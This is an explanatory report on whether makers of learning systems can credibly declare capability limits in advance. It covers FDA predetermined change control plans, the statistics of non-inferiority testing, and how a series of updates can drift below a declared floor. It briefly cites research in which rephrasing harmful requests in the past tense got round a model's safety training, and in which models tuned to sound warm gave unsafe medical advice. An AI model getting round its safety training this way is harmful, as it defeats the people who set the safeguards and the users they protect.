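# Can developers of learning systems credibly declare capability limits in advance?

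## What would it mean to declare a learning system's limits in advance?

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data and may change again through retraining, updates or use. Examples include spam filters, programs that read chest X-rays and chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer who declares such a system's limits goes beyond describing what it does and states in advance its minimum performance, where people may use it, what it cannot do and how it may change. Together these statements make up the system's capability envelope.

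The demand for such declarations comes partly from how regulators work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) contrasts this with AI-enabled devices, which are normally expected to change. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 of them. Companies that build large language models face a similar problem with more unknowns, because users can ask a model for almost anything and some of its abilities surprise the people who trained it.

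### How a learning system gets its abilities, and how they change

A programmer who builds a tax calculator writes each rule by hand and can find it later in the code. Training produces no such readable rules. The model, the part of the system that turns inputs into outputs, is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The result is a very long list of numbers. No number is labelled "detects falling blood pressure", and none shows where that ability stops, so developers find a system's limits mainly by testing it.

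Some models do only one job, but a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can attempt a very wide range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers first train such a model on an enormous and varied body of data, then refine it with further training, then combine it with other components, such as content filters and web access, to make a product. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model to adapt it to a particular task or make it more useful in general. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can do it, not only the original developer.

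The rest of this section uses the invented example of a manufacturer that sells an intensive care alarm trained on patient data. The alarm reads heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level from the bedside monitor and sounds when the pattern suggests the patient is becoming unstable. A language model, which the manufacturer rents from another company, writes a one-line explanation on the nurse's screen. This system can change in four ways.

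Planned retraining is the most orderly way for a learning system to change. The manufacturer of a patient alarm, for example, collects new patient data, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. Between releases the alarm is a locked system, meaning that its trained model stays fixed until the developer deliberately replaces it. But retraining can add capabilities that nobody planned. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), since replaced by an August 2025 edition, describes a hypothetical manufacturer that retrains a patient alarm to make it more sensitive. The alarm's sensitivity does not change, but the new version can predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not do.

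With automatic updating, software changes the model while it is in use, for instance by adjusting it every night to the ward's own patients. The FDA calls this "continuous learning" and distinguishes it from changes in which a person acts, reviews or decides.

Users can also change a system's output without changing its weights. If a nurse tells the alarm that a patient's heart rate always runs low, the software stores the note and its next explanation changes. Such memory and context build up separately for each user or ward.

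Finally, a supplier may replace a component. If the company that owns the rented language model replaces one version with another, the alarm's explanations change even though its manufacturer has done nothing. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on writing requirements for AI agents (systems that act through software tools), treats a system as unstable if its model, tools, prompts or policies can change while the specification stays the same. By that standard, a system that contains a locked model can easily be unstable.

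### Capability, performance, behaviour and use

Capability is what a system can do. Performance is how well it does it under stated conditions. Behaviour is what it tends to do, and use is what people do with it. People often don't distinguish these in ordinary speech, and many disputed declarations turn out to be about one of them when readers thought they were about another.

Tests measure performance, and capability has to be inferred from it, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*. For software that detects a rare disease, the inference is simple. The software is capable to the extent that it finds the disease when it is present, and does not report it when it is absent, among the patients on whom doctors will actually use it. For a general-purpose model, the inference is much harder. One question in a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) may draw on factual recall, command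 of language and several sorts of reasoning, and a higher score does not show which of them improved.

Jo and Wilson put the difficulty in the terms of classical test theory, which psychologists developed for examining people. An observed score φ is the sum of a true score θ and an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error is random and averages zero, so more questions bring the average closer to the truth. Language models break that assumption. The phrasing of the question (x), the settings of the model (h) and the surrounding context (c) each push the score in a consistent direction, so that for question i

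φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

Asking a thousand more questions under the same settings averages out ε but doesn't change r(h) or g(c). A system may therefore have the ability and still score poorly because of a poor set-up.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which lists fine-tuning on the ability under test, optimised prompts, groups of cooperating agents and whatever tools raise the score most. The framework calls for effort scaled to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. If testers do less than this, others may later get better performance from the model than the testers saw.

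A claim about capability therefore has to specify which system it describes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) identifies a system by its name and version, whether someone has fine-tuned it, how testers accessed it, its settings, its tools and the amount of computation allowed. If any of these changes, the claim is about a different system.

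Behaviour needs to be treated separately from capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls a model's systematic tendencies "propensities" and notes that they differ formally from capabilities. More of a capability improves results, but a propensity can do damage by being too strong or too weak. For example, a hospital alarm that sounds too easily exhausts the nurses, and one that sounds too slowly misses patients. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also observes that a demonstration that a system can complete a task shows little about when it will attempt it.

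A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, which is especially important when declaring limits. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which just rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense got round a model's safety training. They also cite a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

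A hospital might put the alarm to new uses without changing the software, such as monitoring children or deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed.

### The four kinds of limit

For the invented alarm, a capability envelope might contain the following.

| Kind of limit | What the manufacturer declares | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance floor | In adult intensive care, the alarm detects at least 90% of episodes of instability, with at most two false alarms per patient per day | Test results or ward records with a lower detection rate or more false alarms |
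| Permitted use | Trained staff may use it on adults in intensive care, with the listed monitors | A hospital that runs it on children, or a salesperson who suggests doing so |
| Capability ceiling | The system cannot recommend a drug dose | A single input that produces one |
| Limit on change | No new version detects over two percentage points fewer episodes than the original; nothing updates itself in use; the manufacturer tests each replacement language model first | A version that falls below the margin, or a replacement that reaches a ward untested |

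The floor needs two numbers, a detection rate and a limit on false alarms, because an alarm that never stops sounding detects every episode. It also depends on the permitted use, since detecting 90% of episodes in adults does not guarantee the same rate in children. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes such conditions in the claim, so that the developer asserts safety only for named users, data and tools. A more demanding form of declaration adds a mechanism that detects when the system has left the range in which the developer validated it, and then halts the system, reduces its functions or hands over to a person. For example, an alarm validated only in adults could check the patient's recorded age and not start if the patient is a child.

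The ceiling in the table would be unproblematic for an alarm that can only emit a tone, but this device uses a rented language model. A general-purpose model has very probably learned a good deal about drugs, and the manufacturer's instruction to avoid the subject of doses restricts its behaviour without removing that knowledge. The manufacturer may be able to honestly declare only that the device "does not normally recommend a dose". That is a much weaker statement, and a nurse reading the label might not notice the difference.

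Without the limit on change, the other limits describe only the version on sale today.

### Why sampling can show a floor but not a ceiling

A floor is a claim about an average over a population that the developer has described. Suppose the manufacturer gathers 500 episodes at random from wards of the declared kind, and the alarm detects 470 of them, or 94%. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 96%. The whole interval is above 90%, so the sample supports the declared detection floor, even though nobody has examined every patient. This result depends on the quality of the sample, so the FDA wants test data that were not used in training, that represent the intended patients, and that generally come from different sites than the training data.

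A ceiling offers no average to estimate. "Cannot recommend a drug dose" covers every prompt in every language, every tool that someone may connect and every user, including the most patient and skilled, and one success refutes it. Repetition alone causes trouble. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on a single attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts is

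1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a system's chance of success on a single attempt, p, is one in a thousand, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success. Users who make 1,000 attempts between them have a 63% chance of at least one. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses the same calculation to separate accuracy on one attempt from capability over many. It counts a question as within a model's range only if p exceeds a small cut-off, typically between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. A developer who declares that a system "cannot" do something must therefore decide how low a success rate has to be to count as "cannot".

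Larger tests help up to a point. After 3,000 failures in a row, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about one in a thousand for the kind of attempt tested. That figure does not apply to users with a cleverer prompt or a fine-tuned copy. The tester can still truthfully report that 3,000 attempts by stated methods on a stated version produced no dose, but treating that result as a limit on the system's capability assumes that no one else's methods will work better.

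### What makes a declaration credible

Three tests apply to every limit: whether the developer can specify it, whether someone can verify it and whether someone can police it.

Specifying a limit means stating it exactly enough that an observation could show it to be false. "Performs reliably in clinical settings" is too vague to meet this standard. The 90% figure meets it if the manufacturer also defines an episode and names the version. A developer who declares a ceiling on "expert help" with a dangerous task must state which expert and how much help.

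Verification requires evidence that supports the statement and that people outside the company can examine. Bengio and colleagues report that developers leave undisclosed much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that arose and the results of internal tests. Even when developers disclose part of a plan, it can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the elicitation plan described above 75% for matching the likely efforts of attackers, but faulted it for not stating what resources attackers were assumed to have or how much computation would go into fine-tuning. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how thorough the search would be. Verification is also limited by the current science, because many safety-critical industries must meet numerical reliability thresholds, but according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists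 cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

Policing means that someone detects a false declaration and the developer then faces a penalty. Without a penalty, the maker of a bad system can make the same promise as the maker of a good one, so a buyer learns little from either. A likely penalty gives a developer who expects to fail a reason to promise less. Under US law, a manufacturer that departs from a change plan the FDA has authorised will generally have an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the agency can move to seize.

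A limit can pass one test and fail another. The alarm's permitted use is easy to write down but hard to police, because the manufacturer is not on the ward. Its ceiling is hard to verify, though a single screenshot of the alarm recommending a dose would show that it had been exceeded. Its limit on change depends on whether the language model's supplier announces when it replaces the model.

### Before training, before release and before an update

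"In advance" can refer to any of three moments, and the evidence available at each is different.

Before training, there is no system to test, so any statement about what the finished model will be able to do is a forecast based on earlier or smaller models. Models sometimes develop abilities that nobody forecast. Even when the forecast is poor, the developer can make firm promises about its own conduct, for example that it will not sell a version that detects fewer than 90% of episodes.

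Once the model exists but before its release, testers can measure what it can at least do and search for ways to make it exceed its declared limits, but they do not yet have the real users, wards and connected tools. Results before deployment therefore do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap". A safeguard may fail because nobody tested it with the deployed system's permissions and components. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that these can weaken control without any increase in capability.

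A developer knows most about a learning system before an update, when it has the current version's record in service, a candidate to test against it and, if it planned well, a standard fixed earlier. If retraining is planned, the developer can hold the candidate back until the test results are in. Automatic updating removes that pause, so the developer must declare the rule by which software will accept or reject each change, without knowing what the changes will be. Medical regulators have gone furthest in turning such rules into binding documents, through the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists a device's future changes and the tests each must pass.

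## How do medical regulators approve changes before they are made?

Under the FDA's ordinary rule, a manufacturer must generally file a new application, called a marketing submission, when a change alters what a device is for or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This suits a company that redesigns a valve in its infusion pump every few years, but it is a poor fit for the maker of a learning system, because retraining is meant to alter performance and the manufacturer may want to do it several times a year. If it files each time, hospitals keep running the older model during the review. If it stops retraining to avoid filing, the model may fit its patients less and less well as equipment and treatments change.

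Manufacturers can apply to sell a medical device in the US in three ways. Most AI-enabled devices came through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a 510(k) application, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate). A De Novo request is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence. A manufacturer can include a PCCP with any of the three.

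### From a discussion paper to a statute

In April 2019 the FDA proposed in a discussion paper that it review future changes to a device together with the device itself. The manufacturer would set out which changes it expected to make and how it would test each one. If the agency agreed, the manufacturer could make those changes later without asking again. According to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the FDA had been accepting such plans for some time before any statute mentioned them.

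In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change to a device that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval needs neither if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The agency may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device does not function as intended.

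The practical detail is in FDA guidance, issued in draft in April 2023 and in final form in December 2024. The regulatory specialist Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the final version widened the subject from machine learning to AI in general but otherwise stayed close to the draft. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding, and "should" in it indicates only a recommendation. A manufacturer that wants to use its authorised plan must follow that plan. The FDA's authorisation letter cites the plan by title and version number, so it is clear later which text applies.

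The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), a newsletter for compliance staff, reported one change, the removal of references to the Biden administration's AI policy. In the December 2024 text, the agency had described its recommendations as consistent with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, pointed manufacturers to the blueprint for patient characteristics to consider when collecting data, and taken its definition of AI from a Biden executive order.

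The rules seem not to have changed. The FDA's summary of the August edition lists the same three components of a plan. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe a decision flowchart and example scenarios in the August edition, but the December text also had both. The details below come from the December text.

### What a plan contains

A plan begins with a description of modifications, in which the manufacturer lists each change it intends to make, gives the reason for it and sets the performance the changed device must reach. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or software will carry out the updates, and whether every device on the market will get the same update or each hospital will get its own.

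The FDA gives examples of changes that may qualify. A manufacturer might retrain the model on new data from the same kind of patients to improve its accuracy. It might make the software work with another brand of scanner, or add the patient's age as an input. It might tailor the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers, once there is enough data on that subgroup.

The modification protocol comes next and sets out how the manufacturer will build, test and release each change. It starts with the data, which includes a training set, a tuning set for choosing between candidate models, and a separate test set. Keeping the test data separate becomes harder with each update. A developer who runs ten successive candidates against one test set gradually learns which design choices score well on it, and the scores begin to overstate the model's performance. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers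 who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. It also asks how they will determine the right answer for each case, called the reference standard, which for a scan might be the majority verdict of three radiologists.

For retraining, the manufacturer identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger the process, which could be a certain quantity of new data, a fixed date or a sign of drift (a change in the system's real-world performance over time). If the manufacturer also wants to change the neural network's design, for example by adding a layer, it must justify that separately.

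The evaluation plan sets the measurements, the statistical tests and the pass marks before anyone has seen a result. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, since small permitted losses could otherwise add up over many updates. It must also check that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, has not worsened another, such as the false-alarm rate. If a version fails, the manufacturer does not release it and records the failure.

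Baumhardt points out an exception to that last rule. Under the final guidance, only an "unresolvable" failure blocks a change. If the manufacturer investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a corrupted data file, it may test again. Since the manufacturer investigates its own failures, the exception could let weak versions through. Suppose a version is too weak but has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. Its chance of passing at least one of three independent tests is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A plan could reduce this risk by limiting the number of retests.

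The protocol ends with the update procedure, which covers how the new version reaches hospitals, what the manufacturer tells users and how it monitors the device afterwards. The FDA asks whether users can decline an update and whether the manufacturer can return devices to an earlier version if something goes wrong. It also recommends that labels describe only the changes already made, because a label that mentioned planned changes would mislead people using the current version.

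The third part of the plan is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Two changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together. For example, an alarm retrained to ignore brief dips in blood oxygen might work well, and so might the original alarm with a new brand of sensor. But if the new sensor reports real drops in oxygen as a series of brief dips, the retrained alarm could miss them.

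### Deciding whether a change fits the plan

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer decides for itself whether each change fits. It checks that the plan lists the change and that its staff followed the protocol's methods. If both are true, it releases the update and keeps the evidence in its own quality records. The guidance includes no FDA review of the results before release. If the manufacturer later submits another application, it summarises the changes made under the plan, but the agency does not intend to review their adequacy again.

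FDA reviewers examine the test in advance, and the manufacturer then applies it and judges for itself whether the change passes. Detecting a false result depends on inspections and on reports from hospitals.

The ordinary rules apply to any change the plan does not list. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer departed from the protocol, the manufacturer will probably need to submit a new application, because plans contain only changes that would otherwise require one. The FDA illustrates these distinctions with hypothetical devices, three of which appear here.

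| Device | Fits the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder, by the listed methods | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |
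| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Retraining on the same images to find collapsed lungs as well |

The ventilator case is the strictest of these. The plan listed the change, and the manufacturer departed from the plan because it could not use the reference standard it had promised. The FDA still requires a new application. A manufacturer that could choose a new standard after collecting its data could make almost any version pass. In the feeding-tube case, the new function was as accurate as the authorised one, but it was still outside the plan.

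### Limits on what a plan may cover

The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific, testable changes. By statute, every change must keep the device within its intended use, the purpose for which the manufacturer offers it. The FDA also generally wants changes to stay within the indications for use, which state more narrowly which condition the device addresses and in which patients. It allows a few exceptions, such as naming an additional component that works with the device. The FDA restricts changes this way because reviewers would struggle to judge in advance whether a device would remain safe and effective in a new use.

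A plan can therefore improve how a device serves its existing purpose but cannot give it a new one. Regulators in other countries have agreed on the same limit. IMDRF is the forum in which national device regulators align their rules, and its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) lists "focused and bounded" as the first principle of a good plan. The document allows, for example, retraining on newer data to serve more of an existing patient population, provided the original purpose still covers those patients.

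Plans are also hard to extend. A manufacturer that wants to add a change to its plan, or relax a pass mark, will usually need the FDA to authorise the revised plan first. Someone who files a 510(k) for a new device and names an updated device as the predicate must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally cleared, before any changes under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. Without this restriction, a company's new product could be judged against a version that no regulator had examined.

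These limits make a plan easier to check, but they also exclude much of what makes learning systems hard to regulate, because a manufacturer can specify a change only if it can already describe the result it wants.

### The patient-monitoring example

The guidance uses a hypothetical patient monitor to show how a plan handles an expected change and a surprise. The monitor is software for intensive care units and similar wards, and it works like the invented alarm described earlier but without the language model. In the example, the FDA has authorised the monitor with a plan to retrain its model on more data to reduce false alarms.

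The retrained version must have a lower false-alarm rate than the original, by a statistically significant amount. Its sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, must also stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original's, which is the largest loss that the test still counts as "no worse". The FDA uses the placeholders y% for the original sensitivity and z% for the margin, and says that a real plan should give specific figures whenever possible.

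In the usual form of such a test, if s₀ is the sensitivity of the original and s₁ that of the new version, the new version passes when

lower end of the confidence interval for (s₁ − s₀) > −z

Suppose the margin is two percentage points and the manufacturer runs both versions on the same 2,000 recorded episodes. The original detects 1,880 of them (94%) and the new version detects 1,870 (93.5%). The original catches 60 episodes that the new version misses, and the new version catches 50 that the original misses. The 95% confidence interval for the change in detection rate runs from about −1.5 to +0.5 percentage points. The lower end is above −2, so the new version passes. With only 500 episodes in the same proportions, the lower end would be about −2.6 and the new version would fail. A manufacturer therefore needs enough test data to show that any loss is within the margin.

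In the FDA's first scenario, retraining significantly reduces false alarms, and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the label, informs users and documents the change, but does not need a new application.

The FDA describes the aim of this change as "maintaining or increasing" sensitivity, but the test allows sensitivity to fall by less than the margin, z. The margin therefore determines how many extra missed episodes the manufacturer may accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. Choosing it is a clinical judgement as much as a statistical one, and it is much safer for reviewers to agree to the margin before the manufacturer knows what it needs to pass.

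In the second scenario, the surprise mentioned earlier, retraining leaves sensitivity and the false-alarm rate unchanged, but the new version can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add prediction to the device's indications for use. According to the FDA, that requires a new application, because the plan did not include prediction or specify methods or statistics for testing claims about a patient's future state.

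In this scenario, the manufacturer returns to the FDA because it wants to claim the new ability. The agency does not discuss a manufacturer that notices the ability but does not disclose it, or one that never notices it. The version in the scenario would apparently fail the plan anyway, because its false-alarm rate did not fall. But a version that reduced false alarms, kept its sensitivity and also learned to predict instability could pass both tests in the plan, neither of which checks for unplanned abilities.

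Arguably, the rules would catch such a version anyway. The FDA's reason for its answer is that an unlisted modification "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", and a model that reacts earlier might do so even if its maker claims nothing. An alarm that sounds 20 minutes before a patient becomes unstable brings a nurse to someone who still looks well. Depending on how the protocol matches alarms to episodes, the test could count this as a detection or a false alarm. If it counts as a false alarm, the false-alarm rate rises and the version may fail. However, this protection works only if the new ability happens to affect something the manufacturer was already measuring.

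The plan thus controls what the manufacturer may claim and keeps measured performance above a minimum, but it does not limit what the retrained model can do. This may be acceptable for a patient alarm, which can only sound or stay silent. The missing limit would matter more for software that can produce any text a user asks for.

### Automatic updates

The FDA will consider plans that include automatic updates. It regards devices that update automatically as more complex than others, suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic changes, and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying. It accepts in principle that a device could update once a year or less, which would leave it mostly locked, or continuously as it adapts to new data.

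Frequent updates are hard to test in the way the protocol requires. In the calculation above, 2,000 episodes were enough to show that sensitivity had fallen by less than two percentage points, but 500 were too few. A single ward will not produce 2,000 new episodes overnight, so an alarm that adapts to its own ward every night must either be changed on weak evidence or be tested on a stored set of episodes. A stored set from many hospitals may not represent that ward, and its results become less trustworthy the more it is reused.

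No authorised device is publicly known to retrain itself in use. When the FDA issued its December 2024 guidance, the trade news site Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, which discusses the August 2025 edition of the guidance, cautions that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning. Public summaries of the plans leave out too much to rule out an exception.

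Manufacturers' updates under these plans can be quite conventional. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, without an invasive procedure. The FDA authorised the plan together with the original device, which is a locked system. The plan required the updated version to meet the same statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. (Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly identifies as not having it.) The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also compared the update with the previous version in subgroups of patients, to confirm that it was no worse for any subgroup.

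### What happens if a manufacturer departs from its plan

Under the FDA's definition, a manufacturer deviates from a plan when it does not or cannot follow it. Releasing a version that missed its pass mark would be a deviation. But a manufacturer may decide not to make a planned change, or file an ordinary application for it instead.

After a deviation, a device is generally "adulterated and misbranded". These are legal categories, and a device can fall into them without being contaminated or carrying the wrong name. The law prohibits companies from shipping products in either category across state lines. The FDA can seek seizure or an injunction before any patient is harmed.

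The agency can also act earlier, when it decides whether to authorise a plan. For a device that needs premarket approval, it must refuse the plan if it finds that the manufacturer's methods or facilities break the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it may withhold clearance in some cases if the manufacturer's record shows such failures. This makes sense because the manufacturer does much of the later checking alone.

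### How many devices have a plan

Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases and found 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan, the earliest dating from the third quarter of 2023.

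The researchers also examined what the public can learn about each plan, and *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the results. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, testing methods, performance requirements and how users will learn about updates, excluding trade secrets.

| Element | Share of plans for which it was reported |
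|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Among devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to labels or instructions, 33% on messages in the software's interface, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release notes. Just over half used at least two of these methods. A hospital could easily miss that its software now performs differently if its only notice is a revised instruction manual.

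These percentages measure how many summaries report each element, not how useful the information is. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) goes further by scoring the documentation on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance. The 34 radiology AI devices with plans in FDA data up to April 2026 scored from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. For nine of them, the FDA's database and the device's summary disagreed, and the researchers had to resolve the difference by hand.

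None of the radiology summaries described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. Manufacturers may have included these in the confidential plans that the FDA reviewed. But a hospital or an independent researcher cannot check a trigger without knowing what it is, so outsiders have to trust the manufacturer and the FDA on these parts of the plan.

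### Why so few manufacturers use plans

Dabek and colleagues call low use a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that the barriers to use have not yet been identified. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience could generally access the process, which is evidence against the idea that only large, experienced companies can manage it.

Timing partly explains why so few devices had plans. The FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024, near the end of the second of the three years studied. In radiology, 22 of the 34 devices with plans received clearance in 2025, so use is growing. But timing cannot be the whole explanation. If the 794 authorisations were spread evenly over the three years, about 265 came in 2025. Even if all 43 plans came from that year, fewer than one in six of its devices would have had one.

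Cost probably matters too. IMDRF notes that a plan takes extra preparation, raises initial costs and can delay a product's launch. A manufacturer that expects only one major update might spend as much effort on the plan as on the application it would replace. The savings come from repeated updates, and a company launching its first product may not know whether it will make any.

IMDRF suggests that manufacturers worried about delay add the plan later, with their first application for a change. According to Baumhardt, however, the US FDA does not let manufacturers establish a plan through a Special 510(k), a streamlined route for changes to a company's own device, and its electronic form rejects attempts to do so. A manufacturer that wants to add a plan with its first change must therefore give up the easier route, although it can use a Special 510(k) to revise an existing plan.

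The restrictions on what a plan can include may also deter companies. A manufacturer must know what it will want to change, describe it precisely and stay within the device's current purpose. A plan often cannot include the commercially attractive changes, such as detecting a second disease. Companies that sell internationally face another difficulty, because countries differ on which changes need review, and a plan written for one regulator may not suit another.

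The count of authorised plans could also understate manufacturers' interest in them. If a manufacturer and the FDA cannot agree on a plan, the FDA may authorise the device after the manufacturer withdraws the plan. The figures count such a device the same way as one whose manufacturer never proposed a plan. Without a count of withdrawn plans, it is impossible to tell how much of the low figure is due to lack of demand and how much to disagreement during review.

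The FDA refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on medical images, from 510(k) review. According to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, the decision reaffirmed predetermined change control plans as the agency's preferred way of managing changes after a device goes on sale. This gives manufacturers of such software a stronger reason to write these plans.

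### Rules in other countries

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar idea. Whenever a provider makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system, the Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after sale does not count as a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

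*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies two problems with this. The Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about future changes, so it is unclear whether a vague description would qualify. The term "substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate medical device regulation, so a manufacturer that retrains a diagnostic model may have to assess the same change under two tests.

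Manufacturers of medical devices do not have to comply with these provisions yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

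In 2023, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators jointly published guiding principles that call for planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable. IMDRF's 2026 document is intended to make more countries' approaches consistent, but it creates no legal requirements, and IMDRF acknowledges that some countries may not accept plans for changes at all.

Japan has had its own scheme, called IDATEN, since 2020. The regulator first approves a manufacturer's plan for future improvements, and the manufacturer then notifies the regulator of each change instead of applying for another approval. The FDA, by contrast, may learn of a change only when it inspects the manufacturer or receives the next application.

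## Can a series of acceptable updates end outside the limits?

The tests in a change plan cover one update at a time, but a manufacturer may release dozens of updates under the same plan. The series can end below the declared performance floor even if the manufacturer follows the plan every time. Small permitted losses can add up, and each extra test gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. Performance can also fall between updates because patients and hospitals change.

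### The two errors in a non-inferiority test

The non-inferiority test in the patient-monitoring example begins with the assumption that the new version is unacceptable, and the manufacturer needs evidence strong enough to reject that assumption. With s₀ and s₁ again standing for the sensitivity of the reference and new versions, and δ for the margin, the two possibilities are

H₀: s₁ ≤ s₀ − δ (the new version is worse by the margin or more)

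H₁: s₁ > s₀ − δ (any loss is smaller than the margin)

A false approval occurs when a version passes even though its true loss is at least as large as the margin. The manufacturer sets the rate of this error in advance. With a 95% confidence interval, a version whose true loss equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. With a 90% interval, the chance is 5%.

A false rejection occurs when an acceptable version fails the test. The rate of false rejections depends mostly on the amount of test data, so a small test set mainly holds back good updates. In the patient-monitoring calculation above, the margin was two percentage points and the two versions disagreed on 5.5% of episodes. A new version exactly as good as the original would then pass about 97% of the time with 2,000 test episodes, but only about 48% of the time with 500.

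### Ten permitted losses

Suppose the alarm starts with a sensitivity of 90%, the margin is two points, and the plan compares each version with the one before it. A version just above 88% is acceptable, then one just above 86%, and after ten updates sensitivity can be close to 70%. Every version meets the criterion, so more test data would not expose the problem. The decline would usually be slower, because a version that loses almost the whole margin rarely passes. But in the 2,000-episode test, a version that loses one point passes about half the time, and ten such losses would lower sensitivity to 80%.

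If the plan instead compares every version with the original, an acceptable version cannot fall below 88%, but unacceptable versions can still pass by luck. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) calculates this risk with the same formula as for repeated attempts at a task. If ten unacceptable candidates are each tested independently at a 5% error rate, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For fifty unacceptable candidates, it is 92%. If only two of the ten candidates are unacceptable, it is about 10%.

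Comparing updates with the original version also doesn't protect improvements. If earlier updates have raised sensitivity to 96%, later ones can lose nearly all of that gain and still pass. The FDA's additional comparison with the most recent version prevents a sudden drop, but sensitivity could still fall from 96% to 88% in small steps.

### Simulations of bio-creep

Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual loss that results when each new treatment only has to be no worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. A new version was acceptable if it improved on the reference in sensitivity or specificity and lost no more than five points on the other measure.

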